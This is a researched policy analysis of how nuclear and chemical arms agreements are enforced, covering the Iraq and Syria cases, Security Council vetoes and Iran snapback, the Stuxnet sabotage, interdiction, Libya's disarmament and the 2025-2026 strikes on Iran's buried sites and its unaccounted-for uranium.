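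After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant chemical or biological stocks. In 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

The agencies had good reasons to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors in the 1990s. But analysts then interpreted each new piece of evidence in light of this suspicion, so the evidence did not test it independently. No near deadline ruled out further inspections, though keeping a large invasion force waiting in Kuwait was expensive. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

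The mistake over Iraq made people more sceptical of a later accusation that was true. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The British government blamed Syria's government and sought support for military action. Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and the House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272. About two weeks later, UN investigators confirmed that sarin had been used.

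Roberts notes that Iklé wanted evidence of a violation that the public would regard as authoritative and impartial. The evidence on al-Shifa and Iraq did not meet that standard, and in both cases the governments that wanted to use force also had the final say on whether it was good enough.

### The Security Council veto

A substantive resolution of the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but it may vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

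A permanent member of the Security Council can also use its veto to protect its allies. The United States has repeatedly vetoed resolutions critical of Israel. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN's expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). North Korea was by then supplying Russia with ammunition for its war in Ukraine. The threat of a veto often prevents a vote, because governments rarely press for a resolution they know will fail.

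The founders of the UN accepted the veto partly because trying to coerce a great power could start a world war. That danger is greater now that all five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons. The American negotiator Bernard Baruch nevertheless demanded in 1946 that no veto protect violators of a nuclear ban.

Requiring approval can also prevent mistakes, but only if governments respect a refusal. In March 2003 France threatened to veto a resolution that would have cleared the way for the invasion of Iraq. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their draft, and the invasion went ahead.

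### Reversing the veto in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions, and Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. The negotiators therefore included a clause, known as *snapback*, that allowed sanctions to return despite such a veto. A party to the deal could notify the Security Council of a significant breach, and the Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If the resolution did not pass, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). A Western permanent member could thus restore sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

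The snapback clause made enforcement easier but did little to prevent a false or self-interested accusation, because the accuser did not have to prove anything. In 2020 the United States tried to use the clause two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council said it no longer had the right to do so and treated the attempt as void.

Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). They had little time left, because the resolution behind the clause was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to extend it if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September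 only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained. The draft resolution needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto.

A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the existing arrangement by six months, but the proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They froze Iranian assets abroad, banned arms deals and restricted Iran's missile programme.

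Russia, China and Iran refused to accept this outcome. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, raised the legal objection that the Europeans had skipped the deal's 35-day procedure for settling disputes. Britain replied that the snapback clause required only a notification from a party that believed there had been a significant breach. China also argued that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal. Russia's ambassador said there had been no snapback and would be none, and Iran's foreign minister called the revived sanctions "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

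The reversed veto had formally restored the sanctions, but carrying them out required further decisions under the ordinary rules. Snapback revived a Council committee and a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The UN secretary-general proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. The dispute spread to other business, and by August the Council had still not agreed who would lead its committees that year (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The following month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for failing to meet its nuclear obligations. A day later, Russia and China were opposing a push to reactivate the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

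On 17 September 2026, eleven Security Council members voted to extend the mandate of the Iran sanctions panel, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. Russia argued that the matter had left the Council's agenda when the 2015 resolution expired, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France's ambassador said his country would study how to ensure that states enforce the sanctions. The Associated Press mentioned a possible monitoring team that would include France, Germany, Britain and the United States, modelled on the response to the loss of the North Korea panel. Such a team could still collect evidence, but it would consist of Iran's accusers. A future snapback clause would therefore need to appoint and fund the monitors in advance.

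### Approval before, automatic action or review afterwards

Prior approval is the slowest way to authorise an intervention. In the Arden example, debate took 14 of the 34 days left after the first sign. But prior approval lets governments other than the accuser ask for better evidence, as several Council members did over Iraq. A veto can also block action when the accusation is well founded.

Automatic triggers can cut decision time almost to nothing, but the condition that sets them off has to be very reliable. If a single alarm from the 99% accurate test automatically led to an air strike, the enforcer would bomb ten innocent sites for every guilty one. Requiring two independent alarms would reduce this to about one innocent site for every ten guilty ones, which is still a high error rate for bombing but might be acceptable for a temporary shutdown. Snapback was suited to sanctions because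 the Council can lift them if the accusation proves wrong, but its 30 days would be far too slow against a five-day breakout.

Review after the fact adds no delay, because the enforcer acts on its own judgement and justifies the decision later. Scher and colleagues also use this approach in their draft AI agreement. Although a review cannot undo a bombing, it can lead to compensation for the victims and make officials more careful next time. To achieve this, reviewers need access to the evidence and some power over the enforcer.

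According to Human Rights Watch, after the strike on al-Shifa the United States did not publish its evidence, rejected Sudan's call for a Security Council investigation and refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil. Sudan could do little more than circulate a critical study by Michael Barletta, attached to the *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (United Nations, 1998). Idris sued in American courts, which dismissed his claim because they considered the strike a political question. In the Security Council, the United States could have vetoed any resolution against itself.

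A treaty could make this kind of evasion harder by requiring an enforcer to give part of any physical sample to a neutral laboratory before striking. Handing over the sample need not delay the strike, and the laboratory could test it afterwards without the enforcer's permission.

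## Sabotage, interdiction and supervised destruction

Before resorting to an air strike, an enforcer can secretly damage the violator's equipment, seize supplies before they arrive, or send inspectors to supervise the destruction of what the violator already has. If the accusation is mistaken, these methods usually do less harm than bombing, which matters when the evidence is as weak as it was at al-Shifa.

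### Sabotage at Natanz

The best-known sabotage of a nuclear programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Participants told The New York Times in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints much of the newspaper's account. Planning began in 2006, and the first small attacks came in 2008. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and they rehearsed on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered a few years earlier.

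Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), argues that intelligence was the main expense. Much of the knowledge needed to disrupt a plant exists only in its engineers' heads, so the attacker needs spies. An enforcer that discovers a secret plant five days before breakout has no time to gather this intelligence.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges from Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) calls Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but cannot prove it, since these machines often broke anyway. The participants dated the main loss to the summer of 2010, but the inspectors' records, which are better evidence, don't fit that date. The IAEA had cameras at the plant's doors only because Iran had agreed to them. *Iran Nuclear Facility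 Recovers From Cyberattack* (Warrick) describes how the cameras filmed workers carrying out the broken machines and how inspectors then counted them.

They also recorded hundreds of replacements arriving. Production of enriched uranium did not fall. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) calculated that it was about 65% higher in the second half of 2010 than in 2009.

Estimates of the delay nevertheless differ widely. The journalist David Sanger told WGBH (2012) that the official American estimate was 18 months to two years, though some outside experts disagreed. Slayton puts it at less than three months. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) disputes that the worm stalled the programme at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her view that it was "of net benefit to Iran".

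Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. If 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 machines had stood idle for six months, Iran would have lost about three weeks' production. A delay of 18 months is plausible only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, and nobody can observe that. Sanger reported that the Iranians dismissed staff and took working centrifuges offline while they looked for the fault. But Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

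Sabotage of this kind works best while the target does not suspect it. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models a government that sees its project failing and does not know why. The government may conclude that its engineers are incompetent and that the project is no longer worth the sanctions. Once it suspects sabotage, it can blame the attacker for its failures and continue the project. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing but has to keep attacking, because the target would take any improvement as proof that it was about to succeed.

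The worm spread beyond Natanz in 2010, and researchers identified it. Iran then made its own cyberattacks a priority, according to work reviewed in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). In 2012 a program widely attributed to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

Sabotage at Natanz had to be repeated. The Intercept (2021) reported that a fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant there, and that an explosion cut the site's power the following April. Within a week of the explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time, which greatly shortened its breakout time.

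### Seizing goods in transit

*Interdiction* means stopping forbidden goods on their way to the violator. On the high seas, it usually requires permission from the country whose flag the ship flies, because generally only that country has authority over the ship. In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States then let it continue because no law forbade the sale.

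Five months later the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), whose members promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. Boese points out in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* that the initiative is voluntary and gives governments no new legal powers. Its value lies in preparing members to act together, as officials get to know their counterparts, navies practise boarding ships, and the United States negotiates agreements that speed up permission to search. By June 2005 it had signed four of these agreements, including ones with Panama and Liberia, which register more foreign ships than any other countries. The initiative now has 116 members, according to AIDN, an Australian defence industry network.

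The most famous seizure was that of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya in October 2003. A black-market network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold the parts. American, British, German and Italian officials arranged for the ship to divert to the Italian port of Taranto, where they removed five containers. The ship had been less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*.

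The Bush administration presented this as a success for the PSI. But John Wolf, who had been the State Department's senior nonproliferation official during the operation, told Boese that it was "separate" and came out of earlier efforts to uncover Khan's network. Identifying which ship to divert can take years of intelligence work, even though the diversion itself takes days.

Even a successful seizure may catch only part of the supply. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes the cargo seized at Taranto as the fourth shipment from Khan's Malaysian factory. Officials there also missed some parts aboard the same ship, and those parts reached Libya in March 2004, according to Business Recorder. By then Libya was disarming, and it reported the parts to the IAEA.

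Interdiction works best against a buyer that cannot make what it needs. Such a buyer can change its routes and suppliers, but it still depends on imports. Libya, for example, was buying a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts, so there were many shipments to intercept. Iran learned to make most of its own centrifuge parts, so seizing a shipment does much less to stop it.

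### Why Libya disarmed

On 19 December 2003, eleven weeks after the seizure, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then opened ten undisclosed nuclear sites, according to *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004). Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* records that more than 4,000 centrifuges left the country by air and that Libya destroyed about 3,000 chemical munitions. Libya also handed over blueprints for a bomb, which no attack from a distance could have recovered.

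American officials credited the seizure and the invasion of Iraq that March. The timing only partly supports this. Secret talks had begun six months before the ship was stopped, and Libya had offered to discuss its programme in the 1990s. But before the seizure Libya had not set a date for American and British experts to visit its weapons sites, and they arrived within two weeks of it.

The political scientist Reid Pauly's explanation in *They Will Laugh at Us* fits this sequence. He argues that Libya had believed American military threats since the air strikes of 1986 but had defied them anyway. Until the late 1990s it thought, correctly, that Washington wanted to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, whatever he did about weapons. After that it feared that a confession would only bring more punishment. It gave way when Britain and the United States convinced it that disarming would end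 the pressure. It admitted only what it knew they had already discovered. On this account, the seizure mattered more because it showed Libya that concealment had failed than because it removed parts.

Other evidence suggests that Libya gave up a programme it valued but was unlikely to complete. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, describes it in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* as a series of failed initiatives, although senior officials thought they were five years from a weapon. Supporters of the deal expected the economy to revive once sanctions ended, but many of those she interviewed already felt cheated. In 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. The enforcers' later conduct has therefore made it harder to offer other states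 the same deal.

### Destroying Iraq's weapons

The UN attempted supervised destruction on a much larger scale in Iraq. The April 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with everything except the nuclear programme, which went to a special IAEA team. Roberts thinks the existing arms control treaties were essential to creating the will to impose such harsh terms.

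The inspectors followed a 43-day air campaign that had tried to destroy the same weapons, so the results of the two can be compared.

| Programme | Air campaign, 1991 | Inspectors, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Began with two known sites on the target list | Identified more than 20 sites; removed the last known highly enriched uranium in 1994 |
| Chemical | Badly damaged the main production complex; tens of thousands of munitions survived | Supervised the destruction of about 38,500 filled and empty munitions, 690 tonnes of agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients |
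| Biological | Missed the main factory, al-Hakam, which planners did not know about | Demolished al-Hakam in 1996 |
| Long-range missiles | Flew about 1,500 sorties against mobile launchers, with no confirmed kill | Supervised the destruction of 48 missiles; accounted for 817 of the 819 that Iraq had imported |

The bombing interrupted Iraq's crash effort to make a nuclear weapon from its reactor fuel. But pilots could attack only what intelligence officers had already found, and they could not tell what had survived. At the chemical complex, bombs wrecked a bunker full of sarin rockets and left it too dangerous to enter, so inspectors sealed it without counting its contents.

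The inspectors could question scientists, compare import records with declarations and return to the same building. The work was slow. Destroying the main chemical stocks took from 1992 to 1994, and Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme until 1995. By then inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could use. The inspectors' accounts were incomplete, and between 2004 and 2011 American troops found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions, many of them corroded.

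### What kept the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq had lost the war, but its government still controlled the country, and the inspectors had no troops. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. That September they held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team refused to return documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq gave way both times under pressure from the Security Council, with American forces still in the region.

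Such threats worked for a limited time. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb, Iraq agreed to open presidential sites that it had closed to inspectors. It suspended cooperation again less than six months later. In December the inspectors withdrew, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. It could justify this partly by citing revelations that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi government.

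The bombing of Iraq in 1998 ended what access weapons inspectors had. The threat of force reopened the country to them, and they returned in November 2002 under a new body called UNMOVIC, as an American invasion force gathered. In less than four months UNMOVIC visited 411 sites and supervised the destruction of 72 missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

The effect of sanctions is harder to judge. The Security Council had promised to end the ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq disarmed, which gave Saddam Hussein a strong reason to comply. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that ending sanctions was his main aim and that this helped to explain why he gave up the weapons. But American officials repeatedly said that sanctions would stay while he ruled, which weakened his incentive to comply, much as the demand for regime change had in Libya. The embargo also limited the money and imports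 Iraq could use to rebuild its weapons programs, but it caused great hardship for ordinary Iraqis. Sanctions probably did more than the threat of force to stop Iraq from restarting those programs after inspectors left, though the threat probably did more to get inspectors into particular sites.

### Syria's declared and undeclared weapons

After the sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, President Obama threatened to strike Syria. Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed disarmament instead and agreed on a plan with the United States on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients.

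Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, first made sure that Syria disabled its production equipment. This took until the end of October, ten weeks after the attack. The last declared chemicals left by sea in June 2014, during the civil war. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals. Air strikes could have killed people near the stores and released some of the chemicals, and would have left Syria with the rest.

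Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found traces of undeclared nerve agents, and the government repeatedly amended its account. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government, and laboratory tests linked the sarin to ingredients from Syria's original stockpile. Five weeks before the attack, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over Syria's earlier use of chemical weapons.

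The United States fired 59 missiles at the air base from which it said the attack had come. The following year it joined Britain and France in bombing three chemical weapons sites, but neither operation established how much of its chemical arsenal Syria still had.

President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Israel bombed suspected weapons sites within days, and the OPCW's director-general warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence. The new government invited the inspectors back. In 2025 the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites were connected with Syria's chemical weapons programme, while Assad's government had declared 27.

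### Access and consent

Inspectors on the ground accounted for far more material in these countries than anyone did from a distance, but access alone was not enough. In Syria they worked largely from the government's own list, so they could verify that the declared weapons were removed but did not know what the list left out. In Iraq they had wider powers and used them to find what the government had hidden. Libya actively helped, and its disarmament was the fastest and the closest to complete.

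Access also depended on conditions that an enforcer cannot rely on. Iraq had been defeated, Libya wanted to end its isolation, and Syria faced an imminent attack while its most important ally pressed it to accept a deal. A strong state that wants to keep its programme may refuse access. If Iraq in 1998 is typical, bombing such a state will destroy some of its equipment and leave the enforcer knowing less about the rest. The attacks on Iran since June 2025 are a test of this prediction.

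## Reaching hidden and buried sites in Iran

Iran built several of its nuclear facilities underground. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and some were bombed again in the war that began in February 2026. The two campaigns show how far an enforcer can reach into a *hardened site*, a facility protected by depth, rock or reinforced concrete.

To destroy a buried plant from the air, an attacker must know exactly where it is and how it is laid out, because a bomb that lands fifty metres from the underground hall may only break rock. The attacker also needs enough control of the air to get heavy bombers over the target, and a weapon that can reach the hall or damage it from above. Afterwards, the attacker needs a way to check the result, since damage eighty metres down can't be seen from the surface.

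### The strikes of 22 June 2025

Israel began the campaign on 13 June. It bombed the Natanz enrichment plant and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. In the following days it damaged buildings at the Isfahan nuclear complex and an unfinished reactor at Arak. But as Davenport (2025) points out in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, Israel had no weapon that could destroy Iran's deepest sites. The United States had the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) bomb. Only the B-2 stealth bomber carries it in service.

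The American attack in the early hours of 22 June used about 125 aircraft, including fighters and dozens of refuelling tankers. Seven were B-2 bombers, each carrying two GBU-57 bombs. Within 25 minutes they dropped twelve of these bombs on the Fordow enrichment plant and two on Natanz, according to *The US Strike on Iran's Nuclear Sites* from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan.

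General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that no Iranian fighters took off and that Iran's air-defence missiles did not seem to have detected the bombers. Israel had been attacking those defences for nine days. An enforcer without such an ally would have had to attack them itself, which takes time and gives warning.

The B-2s flew from Missouri and back in about 36 hours, but the preparation took much longer. According to the Pentagon's account, reported by Lopez (2025), in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*, intelligence officials showed an officer photographs of a large construction project in Iran's mountains in 2009. He and a colleague then studied Fordow for 15 years. They concluded that no existing American weapon could destroy it and worked with industry to develop the GBU-57, which took hundreds of test shots. (This simplifies the history a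 little, since engineers had tested an early version of the bomb by 2007.)

Those years did not add to the response time, because the United States had finished the work before it decided to attack. An enforcer that found a buried plant late would have to use whatever bombs it already had.

### Fordow's depth and the bomb's reach

CISAC gives Fordow's estimated depth as 80 to 90 metres and says the GBU-57 can penetrate up to 61 metres (200 feet) of reinforced earth or concrete. On those figures, a single bomb would stop 20 to 30 metres above the plant. The real gap was probably wider, because Fordow lies under rock.

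A formula that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, derived from penetration tests shows how much the ground matters:

*z* = 0.000018 × *k* × *n* × (*m* / *a*)^0.7 × (*u* − 30.5)

Here *z* is the depth in metres, *k* measures how easily the ground gives way, and *n* depends on the shape of the bomb's nose and is about 1. The bomb's mass is *m* kilograms, its cross-sectional area is *a* square metres, and its impact speed is *u* metres per second. For a bomb of 13,600 kg that is 0.8 metres across and strikes at 305 metres per second, the formula gives a depth of about 6.3 × *k* metres.

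Soil fill has a *k* of about 10, which gives a penetration depth of 63 metres, close to the published 200 feet. Concrete and medium-strength rock have a *k* of about 1, which gives only 6 metres. The formula is approximate and the bomb's true performance is secret, but the published figure probably describes soil better than solid rock. The explosion also damages rock below the point where the bomb stops, but this damage is very unlikely to extend 70 metres.

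The planners therefore aimed at openings in the rock. Caine said the aircraft dropped six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days earlier, and the first bomb at each shaft removed the cover. The next four were to fall down the shaft and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a spare in case another failed. Detailed knowledge of the layout made up for the bomb's limited penetration. Other governments can plan against this method, for example by building ventilation shafts with bends and blast doors.

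### Rival estimates of the damage

President Trump said at once that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Over the next ten days, official estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years. Davenport collects the main estimates.

| Date in 2025 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | Programme set back by "maybe a few months" |
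| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Ability to build nuclear weapons set back "by many years" |
| 29 June | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months" |
| 2 July | Pentagon | Programme set back by one to two years |

Grossi and the Israeli commission could both have been right, because these estimates do not all measure the same thing. Rebuilding three industrial sites could take years, while installing one cascade in a new place might take months. That cascade, if it used good centrifuges, could then enrich enough of the 60% uranium for a bomb in about three weeks.

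The sources also had different interests. The Pentagon and the Israeli commission were judging their own governments' attacks. The Defense Intelligence Agency had less reason to exaggerate the damage, but it wrote its assessment within days, and neither it nor Grossi had access to the sites.

Officials who described the leaked assessment to CNN said that the centrifuges were largely intact. But Grossi had told the IAEA's board on 23 June that he expected very significant damage at Fordow, because centrifuges are very sensitive to vibration. Grossi's view is more physically plausible if the bombs exploded where the planners intended. Caine could confirm only that the bombs had hit their aim points and worked as designed. Lopez reports that he left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. Inspectors could have settled much of this by going inside.

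Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the surviving uranium hardly mattered because a bomb needs uranium metal and Iran had lost the plant that would turn its enriched gas into metal. The argument is serious, since destroying one indispensable step can stop the whole process. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, strikes have destroyed Iran's only uranium milling and conversion facilities. But a workshop that makes a few dozen kilograms of metal can be much smaller than an industrial plant, and Iran had already made small amounts of uranium metal in 2021. Rubio's argument therefore depends on finding any replacement workshop before it has made the metal.

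Iran does not seem to have resumed enrichment within the months Grossi thought it would need. *The Deadlock Surrounding Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, reports that he said in late 2025 that satellites had shown some activity near the damaged sites but no sign of enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* found no concerted effort to rebuild by September 2026. Neither finding refutes Grossi's estimate, which was about what Iran could do if it chose to. Satellites might also miss a small cascade underground.

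### The missing uranium

When Israel attacked, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains about 265 kg of U-235, or 10.6 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, which is why officials and journalists usually say it is enough for ten or eleven bombs. A state rushing to enrich it further would leave more U-235 in the waste and have enough for about nine.

The stock is small and easy to move. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and is fed into centrifuges as a gas. In this form, the whole stock would weigh about 650 kg and fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds. Safe storage requires dividing it among many small cylinders, but a few trucks could carry them all.

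Iran had nine days between the first Israeli strikes and the American ones to move the cylinders. It had threatened to move them if attacked, and after the first strikes it told the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Vice President JD Vance acknowledged on 23 June that the United States did not know whether it had destroyed the uranium. He said the aim had been to bury the material and prevent further enrichment.

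The attack on Isfahan fits that aim. Caine reportedly told senators that the United States had no weapon able to destroy the site's deepest tunnels, where Iran may have been storing uranium. Davenport suggests that the cruise missiles may have been intended to block the entrances instead.

An Iranian law that took effect in July 2025 halted cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received guarantees for the safety of its sites and scientists, and for what it regards as its right to enrich. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran had lost trust in the agency, mainly because it had not condemned the attacks. But Grossi had condemned them before the Security Council on 20 June, two days before the American strikes. According to INSS, inspectors later made twelve visits to Iran, but none to the bombed sites.

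Grossi has since had to estimate where the uranium is. In late 2025 he thought all of the 60% material was still at the bombed sites. In March 2026 he said more than 200 kg was in the Isfahan tunnels and some was at Natanz. By September the IAEA could no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency's figure of 440.9 kg still referred to the stock on 13 June 2025. The agency aims to check this kind of material every month.

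American intelligence agencies are more confident than the IAEA. Two sources told CNN in June 2026 that the agencies knew where all the uranium was, mainly because they watched the sites continuously from above. Such surveillance might show that nobody has taken cylinders out through a watched entrance, but it cannot show how many cylinders are inside or whether some were removed before it became continuous. The IAEA's caution is therefore more convincing, particularly since the American claim comes from anonymous sources.

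### Plans to seize the uranium

Bombing could not remove the uranium, so the United States considered sending troops to get it. In March 2026, nearly three weeks into the new war, Republican senator Rick Scott said that nobody had briefed him on a way to retrieve the uranium "without boots on the ground", according to Fortune (2026).

By May the US armed forces had prepared a plan to capture Iran's uranium. According to Bertrand and Cohen's CNN report *US military rushed to prepare ground mission to capture Iran's uranium*, Caine left a NATO meeting in Brussels on 19 May and hurried to Florida for a briefing on the plan at the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. The operation would have needed a large ground force, including hundreds of special operations troops. When the idea returned in July, ynet's *US mulls sending special forces into Iran* (2026) cited a New York Post report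 that it could take thousands of troops, with bomb-disposal teams and soldiers to secure escape routes. Trump spoke of "two weeks on the ground", according to Al Bawaba's *Two Weeks on the Ground* (2026).

Most of these people would not have handled any uranium. The entrances had been bombed, so engineers might first have had to dig their way in, and Iran might have set traps in the tunnels. If a cylinder leaked, its contents would react with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, a toxic and corrosive gas. Other troops would have had to hold the area against drones and missiles. CNN's sources also said that the uranium was at several sites, mainly Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow. One source said that the US would essentially have to invade. Unless the Americans seized every site at once, Iran could try to move the remaining uranium.

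Even a successful raid might not have ended the danger. Nuclear experts doubted that soldiers could find and verify all the uranium, let alone remove it safely under attack. If they missed a tenth of it, Iran would still have had 44 kg, just enough for one bomb if further enrichment left little U-235 in the waste. Soldiers could have weighed and tested what they found, but they would have had only the old estimate of 440.9 kg to compare it with.

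Trump halted the plan. According to Bertrand and Cohen, advisers warned him that it would probably provoke severe retaliation, prolong the war and further damage the world economy. One fear was that the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, would close the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea while the Strait of Hormuz was already shut. Military commanders rated the risk to special operations troops between "high" and "extreme", and Trump worried about American casualties. These details come from anonymous officials, but Trump also said publicly that he had rejected such a plan as too risky (Times of Oman, *Trump reveals he rejected 'too risky' military plan*, 2026).

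Removing uranium with the host state's consent can take far fewer people. In 1994 Kazakhstan let the United States take away about 600 kg of leftover Soviet highly enriched uranium. A team of about thirty Americans packed it in roughly a month, and military aircraft flew it out. Iran's uranium would be harder to recover because much of it is probably behind blocked entrances. Still, the difference between thirty people and thousands of troops is mostly due to the lack of consent.

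For a time Trump seemed to be seeking that consent. PBS reports that on 29 May, ten days after Caine's trip to Florida, Trump wrote that the United States would retrieve the uranium together with Iran and the IAEA and then destroy it. Two weeks later an American official said Iran had agreed to this in principle, but acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to do it.

### The enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen

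On 12 June 2025, after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing first, and they have not seen the plant since.

The IAEA told member states on 13 November 2026 that it "does not know" the exact location of the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nor did it know whether the plant contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnel network, where the agency thinks Iran also keeps much of its 60% uranium. The IAEA asked for access because it had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

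If the diplomats are right, and the plant and the store are connected underground, Iran could move cylinders between them without satellites detecting it. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the plant has working centrifuges. The vehicles might belong to repair crews or guards, or they might be moving uranium. An enforcer watching from above would have to decide whether to attack before knowing what the vehicles were doing.

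Inspectors might therefore have recorded the plant's position and contents if the Israeli attack had begun a few days later. Few of the damage estimates included this lost opportunity. Iran had declared the plant and the inspectors had a date to see it, so the attack gave up a good chance of finding out where it was, even though Iran might have delayed the visit or used the extra days to hide equipment. Defenders of the attack can point to that risk, since Iran had kept the plant secret until the board condemned it.

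### Where matters stood in December 2026

Hopes of an inspection rose briefly in June 2026, when the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement. Grossi said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). The agreement soon collapsed, and American bombing resumed in July. In September Iran said it was "irrational" to expect routine inspections under continuous attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

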